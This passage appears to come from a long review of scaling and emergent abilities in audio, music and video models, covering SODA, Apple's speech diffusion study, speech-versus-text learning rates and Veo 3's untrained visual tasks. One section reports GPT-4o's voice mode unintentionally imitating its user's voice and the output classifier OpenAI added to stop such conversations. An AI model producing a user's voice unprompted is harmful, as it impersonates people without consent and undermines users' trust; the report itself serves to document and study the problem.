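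Vocal range is the distance between the lowest and highest notes in a song. For YuE it was typically 27 semitones, or just over two octaves, compared with about 20 for the two systems with the narrowest range. Vocal range correlates highly with system quality, probably because better systems also sing more freely. Range would be a poor target for developers, since a model could widen it by shrieking, and it can't be applied to instrumental music. It also wouldn't show when a model had begun to scat or sing in harmony.

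Stability AI's results show that automatic scores can fail to reflect an improvement. Its developers heard better structure after they extended the training window, but the three automatic scores for two-minute clips hardly changed. The score for matching the description, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.40. These scores compare the general character of the sound and are not designed to detect whether a theme returns.

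Yuan writes in his essay that "lower loss does not automatically mean better music". He explains that a lower training loss usually brings clearer singing that follows the lyrics more closely, but a model can be stable and follow instructions and still produce something lifeless. The two-stage forecasts used for language models fail for musicality at the second stage, which converts loss into a score, because nobody has a reliable score for musicality.

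The remaining option is to use human listeners, which Yuan considers unavoidable. To detect a sudden jump in a specific skill, a developer would have to ask listeners to rate that skill on a fixed scale across many sizes of one model. An entry such as "can sing multi-part harmony" on a list of emergent abilities doesn't show whether the skill developed gradually or suddenly.

### A voice assistant that copied its user

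Untrained behaviour can also be unwelcome. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice mode based on GPT-4o, a single network that takes in and produces both text and sound. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In a published clip, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

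OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible user messages, which people produce when they use voice mode in a noisy place, such as a car, or when they cough. Spoken conversations also have more turns than written ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

OpenAI doesn't explain why this leads to imitation, but its training method suggests a likely reason. The developers trained the model to answer in the voice of a sample placed at the start of the conversation, and the user's speech gives it a second voice to copy. If the user's turn breaks off after a cough, the most probable continuation may be more speech from the user, which a model that predicts sound can produce in the user's voice.

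On this explanation, the model used a known ability at the wrong time. OpenAI says it was already using the ability to generate a voice from a short clip to create the assistant's official voices, and it had identified similar risks with an earlier product, Voice Engine. Nobody intended the model to copy the wrong voice. The incident is evidence that a developer can know about an ability and still not foresee when the model will use it. It provides no evidence of emergence with scale, because OpenAI did not compare models of different sizes.

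OpenAI responded by training the model on answers in a few approved voices and adding a separate classifier that listens to the output and stops the conversation if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 to 5% of its alarms were false. That share could be much higher in ordinary use, where imitation is rare and nearly all conversations can only trigger false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. It also still called unintentional imitation a weakness of the model, since the classifier stops these conversations without removing the model's tendency to imitate.

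Such safeguards can hide abilities as well as mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says in its section on copyright that the company told the first public version not to sing and built filters to block music. Users of that version could not easily have found out what it had learnt about singing.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that replaced this system in July 2026. Testers tried to get the models to clone voices and impersonate people, starting with a version that had no safety training, and found the models' behaviour "policy-compliant by default". The card doesn't state whether the models declined to copy voices or were bad at it. It gives no figures for a voice classifier and does not mention a model imitating its user unprompted.

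The new design might have removed one cause of the problem. GPT-Live listens continuously instead of waiting for the user's turn to end, so it no longer has to treat a cough as a complete message. But the model also receives the user's voice while generating its own speech. Testing it with requests for voice cloning might not reveal unrequested imitation.

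## The case that sound models improve smoothly and then level off

Most reports of new abilities in sound models come from a single model, or from two or three sizes of the same model. Two research groups have each trained dozens of sound models to fit scaling laws, and both found smooth curves. Some scores climb steadily with scale, others stop improving early, and one barely rises above chance. On this view, making a sound model larger will somewhat improve what it can already do, and some of those abilities will stop improving.

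Early forecasts for models trained on speech alone were pessimistic. Cuervo and Marxer fitted the first scaling law for these models in 2024. According to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), they seem to converge about a thousand times more slowly than text models.

### Sixty-four models of speech and text

In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models called SODA from scratch. A tokenizer turns each second of sound into 100 semantic and acoustic tokens, and the training sequences alternate short stretches of speech with their transcripts. The models learn to read aloud from sequences that begin with the transcript, and to transcribe from those that begin with the speech. The training mixture also includes 5% web text.

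To find the scaling law, the group chose seven computation budgets between $3\times10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, from 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters across the study, and gave the smaller ones more data so that every model cost the same. The loss at each budget traces a U-shape, because a very small model can't learn enough and a very large one gets too little data. The bottom of the U gives the best model size $N^*$ and the best number of tokens $D^*$ for that budget $C$:

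$$N^* \propto C^{0.367}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.579}$$

With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use about 3.8 times as much data but only 2.3 times as many parameters. (The two multiply to 8.8 rather than 10 because the group fitted the two curves separately.) For text, Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Manakul and colleagues think the difference arises because a sound token carries less information than a text token.

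The group also fitted the three-part formula that Hoffmann's group used for text:

$$L = 3.169 + \frac{215{,}886}{N^{0.684}} + \frac{4{,}750}{D^{0.439}}$$

They then trained four final models, each on 500 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 3.26 for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. That is less than 0.1 above the floor. All four models had lower losses than the formula predicted, and the two largest even had lower losses than it predicted for the best possible use of the same computation. A simpler curve with no floor predicted losses that were too low, partly because the final models were smaller than the best size for the computation used. The loss falls smoothly, but these fits can't show where it will level off.

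### What improved and what didn't

The final models learnt from about 303,000 hours of English speech, going through the training data about four times.

| Test | Chance | 135 million parameters | 600 million | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, words wrong | – | 28.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Reading aloud, words wrong | – | 11.2% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Similarity to a sample voice | – | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
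| Acoustic consistency | 50% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Spoken words | 50% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Spoken grammar | 50% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| Written text (HellaSwag) | 25% | 28.7% | 35.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% |

The acoustic test pairs a recording with an altered copy in which the speaker, the background noise or the room changes partway through. The model passes if it gives the original a higher probability. The spoken-word test works the same way with a real word and an invented one, such as "oscillation" and "odenacia". The grammar test uses a correct sentence and an incorrect one, such as "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep". In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a written passage.

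Transcription improved the most, but its gains shrank quickly in percentage points (17.9, then 3.2, then 2.0), which Manakul and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. An error rate can't fall below zero, so gains in points have to shrink eventually. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, progress slowed once and then held steady. Each doubling of the model removed about 38% of those errors between the first two sizes, 22% between the next two, and 24% between the last two.

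Acoustic consistency plateaus much more clearly. The score is the same at 4 billion parameters as at 135 million, and far below 100%. The researchers blame the tokenizer or the quality of the data. Changing the training recipe moved the plateau but didn't remove it. Llama-Mimi, another group's model that learnt from sound without transcripts, scored 73.6% with 1.3 billion parameters and 73.2% with 8 billion.

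On written text, by contrast, the gains grew with model size. Each doubling of the model added 3.3 points between the first two sizes, then 5.8, then 6.6. Among the 64 smaller models, scores on HellaSwag, a text-only test, stayed at 25% while the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.6, then reached 32% as it fell to 3.4. This resembles the loss threshold that Du's group found in language models, and it is the best candidate for an emergent ability in this family of sound models. But HellaSwag is scored pass/fail, and the sound-model group didn't rescore it with a continuous metric.

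### Emergence by two standards

Manakul and colleagues write in their limitations section that they saw no "strong emergent skills" in speech or audio from pretraining alone. But they write in their results section that semantic understanding, which covers the spoken-word and grammar tests, "shows emergence".

The second statement rests on a chart of scores against loss. The group drew a trend line through the 64 smaller models and found that the final models scored above it, which they took as a sign of accelerating gains. But the spoken-word score rose by about 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 points per doubling of model size, so it didn't accelerate with size. The curve bends upward because the loss was close to its minimum and fell by less at each step up in size, which makes steady gains in score look like acceleration when plotted against it. By the fitted formula, the loss fell by 0.38 at the first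 step, 0.11 at the second and 0.05 at the third.

The grammar score technically fits Wei and colleagues' definition, since the smallest model is at chance and the largest is slightly above it, at 52.4%. But that score is too low to count as much of an ability, and each size had only one training run.

The statement in the limitations is instead about untrained skills. In its online experiment log, the SODA team asks "Where is the Emergence?" and compares its models to the GPT-2 era, when developers still had to fine-tune a language model for most tasks. A preliminary model with 600 million parameters could not translate speech or identify a speaker's gender in any meaningful way. SODA's project page, *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, likewise reports that in-context learning "has not yet emerged at this scale". This claim is the more informative of the two and directly contrasts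 with Xiaomi's report of few-shot learning in MiMo-Audio.

### What SODA was too small to show

The two results are compatible if SODA's training stopped short of the threshold. In all, Xiaomi used over 300 times as much speech as SODA. By the time MiMo-Audio's scores jumped, Xiaomi had probably used about 50 times as much speech as SODA just to train speech output. The gap in computation is smaller. Counting both training stages up to the jump, the rule of $6ND$ gives about $1.4\times10^{23}$ FLOPs for MiMo-Audio, roughly ten times what the largest SODA model used in its whole training. MiMo-Audio had also started from a finished text model. The SODA team leaves open whether audio simply needs more scale than text.

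The team also hardly tested few-shot learning, reporting few-shot scores only for transcription. Two solved examples cut the preliminary model's transcription error from 22.0% to 15.2%. This suggests the model could learn something from its prompt, although transcription was already one of its training tasks.

Most SODA models could not have fitted a test like Xiaomi's into the prompt. They were limited to 4,096 tokens at a time, which is 41 seconds of sound. Xiaomi's voice-conversion task has 34 clips, counting the answer, so each could last only about 1.2 seconds. MiMo-Audio uses far fewer positions for the same length of sound and can take in about 22 minutes.

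A fine-tuning experiment suggests that SODA had learnt more than prompting revealed. Manakul and colleagues fine-tuned several 600-million-parameter models to translate speech into English speech while keeping the speaker's voice. On Spanish, a model that started from random parameters scored 3.5 BLEU, one that started from a text model scored 3.0, and SODA scored 13.5. The preliminary model, which had learnt from eight languages and had failed at translation when only prompted, scored 20.9. But the fine-tuning used 557,000 examples, far more than the few hundred that sometimes sufficed in Snell and colleagues' experiments on language models, so it can't show that the skill was about to appear without fine-tuning.

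### Apple's model without text

*Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues at Apple, 2026) studies a diffusion model that learns from speech alone, using 7 million hours of English conversation. The model receives 10 seconds of sound and generates the next 30 seconds as a spectrogram. The researchers tested ten computation budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs and models from about 600,000 to 11.5 billion parameters, and report averages over at least three random seeds.

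The loss follows a slightly modified formula:

$$L = 0.0055 + \left(\frac{0.0638}{N^{0.3995}} + \frac{29.7667}{D^{0.5644}}\right)^{0.7051}$$

$D$ is the number of spectrogram frames, at 80 per second. With the best balance of size and data, the formula gives a loss of 0.0075 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and 0.0061 at $10^{21}$. A further hundredfold increase in computation would lower it only to 0.0058.

Repeated runs make this law more reliable than one based on single runs, but they don't rule out sudden learning. The group fitted the formula to the average loss over the seeds, and Zhao's experiments on language models showed that an average can change gradually even when individual runs jump.

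Apple's formula also implies nearly the opposite split to SODA's, with ten times the computation best spent on 3.9 times as many parameters and 2.6 times as much data. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025) also favoured large models, in this case ones that started from text models and had text mixed into their training. At $2\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, the best model had 7 billion parameters and used 4.2 billion tokens, whereas Cuervo and Marxer's law for speech-only models would have given 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens. All these groups found orderly improvement, but their curves evidently apply to particular designs rather than to speech in general.

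### Counting phonemes

Tests like SODA's grammar test need the probability of a given recording, which is very expensive to compute for a diffusion model. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore judged what their models generated. A recogniser converts the generated speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and a program counts how often each string of one to five phonemes occurs. It does the same for real speech and compares the two sets of frequencies. If $p_G(g)$ and $p_R(g)$ are the shares of string $g$ in generated and real speech, and $m(g)$ is their average, the phoneme Jensen–Shannon divergence is

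$$\text{pJSD} = \frac12\sum_g p_G(g)\ln\frac{p_G(g)}{m(g)} + \frac12\sum_g p_R(g)\ln\frac{p_R(g)}{m(g)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible strings. Real speech uses each half the time, but the model produces one 80% of the time and the other 20%. The divergence is then about 0.05. It would be 0 if the shares matched, and 0.69 if real and generated speech had no strings in common.

This measure improved smoothly with scale for every string length. The researchers predicted it from model size and data using an S-curve of the loss, with an error of about 1% for five-phoneme strings and 4.5% for single phonemes.

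The smoothness is a weak argument against emergence, though. Five phonemes make up about one short word, such as "plant", so a model could match every frequency perfectly and still produce sentences that make no sense. The measure is also an average, like the loss in Michaud's theory, so it would hardly change if a model suddenly learnt one new construction. The Apple group considered transcribing the output and having a language model judge it, but present speech-only models have roughly the language skills of a three- or four-year-old, and speech recognisers transcribe their output poorly.

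### Sound quality reaches its limit first

The Apple group also used programs that estimate how listeners would rate a recording. The estimated ratings of general sound quality soon came within the normal range for real speech and then stopped improving, even though the loss and the phoneme measure continued to fall. A speech model can apparently sound human long before it produces much meaningful speech. In separate experiments, sound quality depended most on how the researchers added noise during training, while the phoneme measure depended most on the hours of training speech.

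This plateau differs from SODA's on the acoustic test, where the models stopped improving well below a perfect score. Apple's models scored about as well as real recordings, so the program had no room left to register an improvement, though listeners might still hear one. Ramapuram and colleagues note that such automatic ratings agree poorly with human ones.

Two other ratings, for how enjoyable and how understandable the content is, did improve predictably. The researchers extended those curves and found that the ratings flattened before reaching the range of real speech, however much computation the model received. That would be a serious limit, but the researchers warn that the extrapolation assumes they chose the right formula. The program that turns spectrograms into sound may also lower the ratings.

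### A model that beat the floor

The group then trained a much larger model, with 16 billion parameters, on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It can produce several speakers, several languages and convincing emotion, but it can't keep a long conversation coherent. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that making speech-only models bigger is impractical with present data and computation, unless someone finds a better way to represent speech or adds text.

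Yet this model's loss was 0.0047, well below the formula's minimum of 0.0055. That minimum must have come from the smaller design, not from speech itself, so a plateau predicted from that design may not apply to another.

It is harder to tell which change took the large model below the floor, because the group made several at once. The model also received the output of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on recordings with transcripts, so text entered the system indirectly. It had 300 seconds of context instead of 10, which makes the next minute easier to predict, and its training data were larger and unfiltered. The phoneme measure improved from 0.225 to 0.181 at the same generation setting, but all these changes together still didn't produce coherence.

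### Music and other sounds

Smaller studies of music and general sound mostly show the same pattern, though few of them include more than three model sizes. *AudioCALM* (2026) built versions of a combined model for speech, sound effects and music on text models of three sizes. Going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters cut the statistical distance between generated and real music from 3.75 to 2.02, but going to 4 billion cut it only to 1.97. Speech errors fell from 2.5% to 2.0% and then 1.8%. As with Amazon's BASE TTS, three sizes are too few to show whether the improvement before the plateau was gradual.

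*Modeling Music as a Time-Frequency Image* (2026) compares models with 315 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger model did not consistently do better on the main quality metric, but its instruments were easier to recognise. *LaDA-Band* (2026), which describes a system that writes accompaniments for singers, reports slightly richer arrangements from larger models. The developers noticed this more in informal listening than in their metrics, so some plateaus in music may just reflect the lack of a good metric. Both papers also suggest that the larger models needed more or better data.

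One recent result doesn't fit a smooth rise from the start. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) compares five sizes of a model that matches recordings with written descriptions and doesn't generate sound. Scores on music and other sounds improved from the smallest amounts of training compute, but speech scores hardly changed until training reached about $10^{18}$ FLOPs. Apple's study began at that amount of compute and SODA's at three times as much. The threshold may be quite different for models that generate speech, but if it is similar, neither study could have detected it.

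## How the density of a sound signal affects what a model learns

A second of ordinary conversation contains about three words, or about four text tokens. A recording of the same second contains far more data, and most of the extra data has nothing to do with the words. Many researchers think this is why speech models learn language so slowly. They usually say that sound tokens have low information density, since each token carries very little of the message. The signal itself is dense in the sense that a model has to process a lot of it for every word.

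Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple count 80 spectrogram frames for every four text tokens, which makes the sequence 20 times as long. Other designs differ:

| Form of one second of speech | Units per second | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | About 4 | About 60 |
| SODA's sound tokens | 100 | 1,100 |
| MiMo-Audio's sound tokens | 200 | 1,550 |
| Apple's spectrogram | 80 frames of 80 numbers | Depends on rounding |
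| CD-quality stereo | 88,200 samples of 16 bits | 1,411,200 |

A sequence of tokens can hold the most information when every token value is equally likely. Audio tokenizers discard about 99.9% of the bits in a CD recording, but their tokens can still hold up to roughly 20 times as much information as the transcript.

### Language as a share of the loss

A rough estimate shows how this could affect training. The figures are only illustrative.

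- Four text tokens at 3 bits each make 12 bits of language per second. (A text model with 10 billion parameters has a loss of about 3 bits, or 2.1 nats, per token.)
- A hundred sound tokens at a loss of 3.5 nats, or 5.05 bits, make 505 bits per second. Many of the smaller SODA models had a loss of about this size.

Language is then about 2% of what the model has to predict. The rest is the speaker's voice, the pitch and timing of each syllable, the room and the microphone. If a model halved the 12 bits of language, its loss would fall only from 3.50 to 3.46. On text, the same improvement would take the loss far below the floor in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

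The results for SODA's 64 smaller models agree with this. Manakul and colleagues found that as the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.4, the spoken-word score rose only from 54% to 58%. The grammar score stayed at chance level, going from 49.3% to 50.0%. A drop of 0.6 nats per token is about 87 bits per second, or seven times the estimated rate for all the language. Nearly all of that improvement must have been in predicting the sound.

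However, a model cannot learn everything that contributes to its loss. Much of the acoustic detail, such as the exact hiss of a microphone, is unpredictable and adds to a floor that the loss cannot go below. According to SODA's fitted formula, the largest model's loss should be only about 13 bits per second above that floor, which is roughly the amount due to language in the estimate. If the formula is about right, language could make up much of what a larger model would still learn. Density would then delay the learning of language but not prevent it, which would fit the theory by Michaud's group that models first learn whatever helps them most often.

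### How much more slowly speech models learn language

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, tried to measure the delay. They trained more than 50 models of 20 million to 823 million parameters on speech alone, using up to 160,000 hours of English, and compared them with the Pythia text models. They used three tests, each with a text and a spoken version. One was the kind of grammar test used for SODA. In Story Cloze, the model gets the first four sentences of a story and should give the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one. In Topic Cloze, the wrong ending comes from another story, so the model only has to favor the ending that fits the topic.

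Until the scores began to level off, each rose as a power of the training computation, $Q \propto C^{\gamma}$. If a text model improves by some amount when its computation grows by a factor $k$, a speech model needs this factor for the same relative improvement:

$$k_{\text{speech}} = k^{\,\gamma_{\text{text}}/\gamma_{\text{speech}}}$$

| Test | Exponent for text | Exponent for speech | Ratio | Increase needed to match tenfold for text |
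|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | About 1,400 times |
| Story Cloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | About 500 times |
| Topic Cloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | About 36 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as language skill growing "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" in speech models, but the factor of a thousand isn't fixed. On the grammar test, a speech model would need almost two million times the computation to match the gain a text model gets from a hundredfold increase, which is far beyond anything they could check.

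Ramapuram and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high, because Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings for every computation budget, which is known to hold back larger runs. Cuervo and Marxer, however, think their extrapolations are too optimistic about speech, because they ignored that scores level off and because the Pythia models had trained for longer than was efficient, which made text look worse than it should. Guessing also scores 50% on all three tests, and a power law fitted to the whole score does not account for this. The ranking of speech and text is much more reliable than the size of the gap.

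Acoustic detail can't explain the whole gap, because these speech models used only semantic tokens. With a vocabulary of 500 and up to 25 tokens per second, the signal could carry at most about 224 bits per second, a fifth of SODA's limit.

Part of the problem may be the content of the recordings. An audiobook can take pages to connect a cause with its effect, but the models could process only about a dozen sentences at a time. Cuervo and Marxer therefore used a speech program to read out computer-generated short stories, which other researchers had created to teach language models common sense. At every model size, models trained on these stories did better on both Cloze tests than models trained on the same amount of audiobook speech. The advantage remained when the test used different voices.

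Cuervo and Marxer also tried shortening the sequences by merging sound tokens that often occur together, as text tokenizers do with letters. This reduced the training data from 10.9 to 6.3 billion tokens. The loss improved with computation much as before, but the language scores were worse, and Story Cloze no longer seemed to improve with scale at all. They call this counter-intuitive and have no explanation. Merging tokens discards nothing, so language remains the same small share of each second of sound. That would explain why merging didn't help, but not why it made the scores worse. A lower token rate alone is evidently not enough to improve language learning.

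### What acoustic detail costs

Manakul and colleagues tested the effect of acoustic detail more directly. They trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each, varying only the kinds of token used.

| Tokens | Spoken grammar | Spoken words | Acoustic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 58.6% | 72.1% | 67.3% |
| Semantic and acoustic | 50.9% | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| Semantic, acoustic and text | 50.4% | 58.1% | 70.4% |

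Adding acoustic tokens raised the acoustic score by about three points but reduced the grammar score almost to chance. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, but the semantic-only model uses 12.5 tokens per second of speech, while the model with both kinds uses 100. The semantic-only model therefore trained on eight times as much speech, about 670,000 hours compared with 83,000, counting repeats. This difference in the amount of speech, rather than the acoustic tokens themselves, could explain the gap in grammar scores.

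SODA's final models make that unlikely. The 1.7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 1.2 million hours of speech, again counting repeats, and used about 17 times as much computation as the semantic model, but it scored only 51.4% on grammar and 60.6% on words. The training data were not identical, but more speech didn't make up for the acoustic detail.

The tests may also work less well for models with acoustic tokens. In the grammar test, if the probabilities include the acoustic tokens, a small difference in how the two recordings sound can outweigh the difference in grammar. The score could then understate how much grammar the model has learned. Researchers could check this by scoring only the semantic tokens.

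Music is a more extreme case. *YuE*, which describes a song generator of the same name, compares four tokenizers on 130,000 hours of varied music. Two of them, Encodec32k and HiFiCodec, produced purely acoustic tokens and reconstructed recordings well, but models with half a billion parameters could not learn to predict these tokens and generated mainly noise or silence. With Encodec32k, the output was still mostly noise at 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Models with half a billion parameters could generate music when the tokenizer combined semantic and acoustic information, although the reconstructed sound was only fair.

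According to the developers, a slight change in the sound can produce quite different acoustic tokens, while semantic information groups similar sounds more consistently. A model trained on acoustic tokens therefore has to learn many different sequences for what a listener would call the same note. However, other researchers had already built a working music generator with Encodec tokens, and the YuE team partly blames the variety of its own data. The team's comparison was also qualitative, so it can't show how much more training the acoustic tokens would have needed.

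### Reducing the load on the model

Using only semantic tokens is the simplest remedy, but the model then doesn't preserve the speaker's voice. In a comparison by Manakul and colleagues, SpiritLM, an earlier model that uses semantic tokens, scored about 0.05 for similarity to a sample voice, while the largest SODA model scored 0.56.

Many developers therefore keep the acoustic detail but use a smaller network to generate it. YuE's main model predicts only the first of eight codebooks, which holds most of the melody and the words. It uses separate tokens for the singer and the accompaniment because a single token for both can lose the words. When the accompaniment was much louder than the voice, encoding and rebuilding the mixed recording raised a speech recogniser's word error rate by more than 20 percentage points, compared with less than 10 for the separated voice.

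Xiaomi's solution in *MiMo-Audio* is to group frames together:

1. The tokenizer produces 25 frames per second, each with eight tokens.
2. A small network with six layers combines four consecutive frames, or 32 tokens, into a single vector.
3. The language model works on these vectors, at 6.25 steps per second, close to the four tokens per second of text.
4. For each step of its reply, another network with 16 layers turns the language model's output back into 32 sound tokens.

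The language model can then work at about the pace of words, while the smaller networks handle detail within each sixth of a second. Grouping shortens the sequence, as merging tokens did for Cuervo and Marxer, but the whole system still has to predict every sound token, so the acoustic detail remains. MiMo-Audio's result was much better than theirs, but it also had far more data and started from a finished text model, so we can't tell from its success how much the grouping contributed.

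Xiaomi also weighted the tokens differently in the loss. In the second stage of training, a text token has a weight of 100, and the eight sound tokens in each frame have weights of 12, 8, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. In a second of speech with its transcript, text makes up about 2% of the tokens but about 31% of the total weight. An error in a word therefore matters far more in training than an error in the fine detail of the sound.

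Developers can also change what the tokens contain. Xiaomi trained its tokenizer together with a language model that had to produce text from the sound tokens, so the tokens had to hold the words in a form that was easy to read. MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer uses the same method, with transcripts and descriptions of sounds as the text. It encodes each second of sound in 125 to 4,000 bits, and even the minimum is about ten times the estimated 12 bits of language. It produces 12.5 frames per second, as do four of the twelve other tokenizers compared in *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer*. The highest rate in that comparison is 80.

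### Video models can do tasks nobody trained them for

A signal's density does not seem to prevent models from learning abstract things, since they can learn them from video, which is much denser than sound. Before compression, a second of video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second takes about 530 million bits, over 370 times as many as a second of CD-quality stereo. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Google's video generator Veo 3 could do many visual tasks without being trained specifically for them.

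The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, gave the model a picture as the first frame and an instruction in words, such as moving a red circle along the white path of a maze to a green one. The model then generated an eight-second video. They tried 62 tasks informally, with 12 attempts each, and measured seven others more carefully. Some of the results allow a comparison with the previous version, Veo 2:

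| Task | Veo 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a 5 × 5 maze, at least once in ten attempts | 14% | 78% |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture, at least once in ten attempts | About chance | 93% |
| Visual analogies with a change of colour or size | Struggled | Solved correctly |
| Visual analogies with a reflection or rotation | Below chance | Below chance |

These scores allow ten attempts, so they are higher than the model's usual performance. If every maze were equally hard, 78% in ten attempts would mean about 14% in a single attempt, and Veo 2's 14% would mean about 1.5%. Because mazes vary in difficulty, the true single-attempt rates are probably somewhat higher. Veo 3 also scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program, and 0.74 at marking out separate objects, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana.

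In the online service, a language model rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think that some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, probably came from this language model. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google language model, could not reliably solve the mazes and symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, so the video model probably produced much of the solutions to those tasks.

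In this paper, "emergent" mainly describes abilities that a model wasn't specifically trained for. Veo 2 and Veo 3 are commercial products released a few months apart, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of scale from other changes, so comparing them can't show that an ability appeared suddenly with scale. The paper also doesn't rule out that the training videos contained similar examples. Veo 3 marked out objects better against a green background than a white one, perhaps because so many videos use green screens.

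Later work supports the claim that these skills can extend to new tasks, but also finds limits. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) reports that a video model trained only on grid mazes with horizontal and vertical moves could also draw diagonal paths through irregular mazes, though less reliably. On a tangram puzzle, it did worse than an image editor, which was twice as large and didn't have to learn to predict every frame.

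A larger study, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), trained an open video model, Wan2.2, on up to a million clips of puzzles and tested it on 50 familiar types of puzzle and 50 new ones. Scores on both sets improved with more clips, then levelled off well below human performance. The best commercial models in the study also scored far below humans. The improvement on new puzzles is evidence of a general skill, but Wan2.2, unlike Veo 3, had been trained by the researchers on similar tasks.

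*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) suggests how a video model might find a solution among so much detail. Many video models are diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise step by step. In the early steps, the model in the paper seemed to draw several possible paths through a maze at once, and it dropped the worse ones later. Noise still hides most fine detail then, so a model may be able to settle on a plan before it fills in the texture. But Apple's speech model also removes noise step by step and still can't produce a coherent long conversation.

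### Learning the same rule from symbols and from video

Most comparisons between dense and compact signals also change the task or the training data. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) kept the task nearly the same. The models had to predict how a Rubik's cube with two pieces along each edge would look after a given series of turns. The camera shows three faces, so the models had to track coloured stickers that move out of sight and return. Some models received only symbols for the colours, and others generated a video.

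| Training material | Parameters | Turns | Views with every visible sticker correct | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, one step at a time | 2.8 million | 20 | 94.0% after the last turn | 0.008 PF-days |
| Symbols, all steps together | 2.8 million | 20 | 99.9% after the last turn | 0.0004 PF-days |
| Video, one step at a time | 1 billion | 9 | 83.7% on average | 3.14 PF-days |

A PF-day is about $8.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Of the two models that worked one step at a time, the video model used about 400 times as much computation as the other and did worse, even though its series was shorter. The rule was therefore easy for a tiny network to learn, and most of the video model's computation went into learning it from pictures. This is better evidence about density than the comparisons of speech and text, where the content also differs. But it concerns only one artificial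 rule, and the symbols both shortened the signal and isolated exactly the features that mattered.

Video models learnt what a cube looks like long before they learnt how its colours move. One model with 270 million parameters drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days of training but needed about 17 times as much to get all the visible stickers right. Similarly, the Apple speech models sounded human well before they produced much meaningful speech.

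The loss was also a poor measure of how well a model had learnt the rule. After 1.5 million videos, the model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than the one with 70 million, but it got 3.7% of the views right, while the smaller model got 41.0%. The larger model overtook the smaller one with more training, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that scale made the skill worse.

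Training with symbols also helped the video models. When Guo and colleagues taught a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the colours as symbols as well, and fed its predictions back to it, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3% with the same number of videos. Transcripts may help speech models in the same way, by giving them a compact version of what they need to learn.

### An abrupt start to reading text in pictures

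Some skills that models learn from dense signals seem to start abruptly. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examines when models that match pictures with captions learn to read words inside a picture. In the test, the model was shown an image of a written caption and had to find the same caption in a set of 3,000.

In three training runs of different lengths, the models gradually got better at recognising objects from the start. They stayed poor at reading until they had processed about 200 million captioned pictures, then improved quickly, eventually finding the right caption more than 70% of the time. Park and colleagues also tested 114 public models of various designs. Models began to read at about the point where they could correctly classify 40% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

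The data contained many pictures with written captions throughout, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the delay. Park and colleagues suggest that training favours the general content of a picture first and symbols later. This would fit the idea that models learn language in a dense signal late because it improves the loss only a little. But the main score counts a caption only if it ranks first, so the right caption could have been moving up the list for some time before the score rose. The model also gets substantial training in this skill, because many captions on the web repeat the words in the picture.

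The model could read a written caption but usually failed to match it with a photograph of the scene it described. The same design succeeded only about 10% of the time, even after training on more than a billion pictures. A larger model reached about 20%.

### Whether sound contains as much to learn

The video results make it hard to argue that density alone prevents a model from gaining abstract skills. But without language, a model may be able to learn more from video than from sound. A clip of a ball rolling through a maze shows the walls, the route and the result of each move. A sound recording of the same ball might reveal only its speed and the floor's material. Most of what speech conveys about the world is in the words, which a model can learn from text with a small fraction of the compute. Ramapuram and colleagues add that speech has no large, carefully written source of knowledge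 comparable to Wikipedia.

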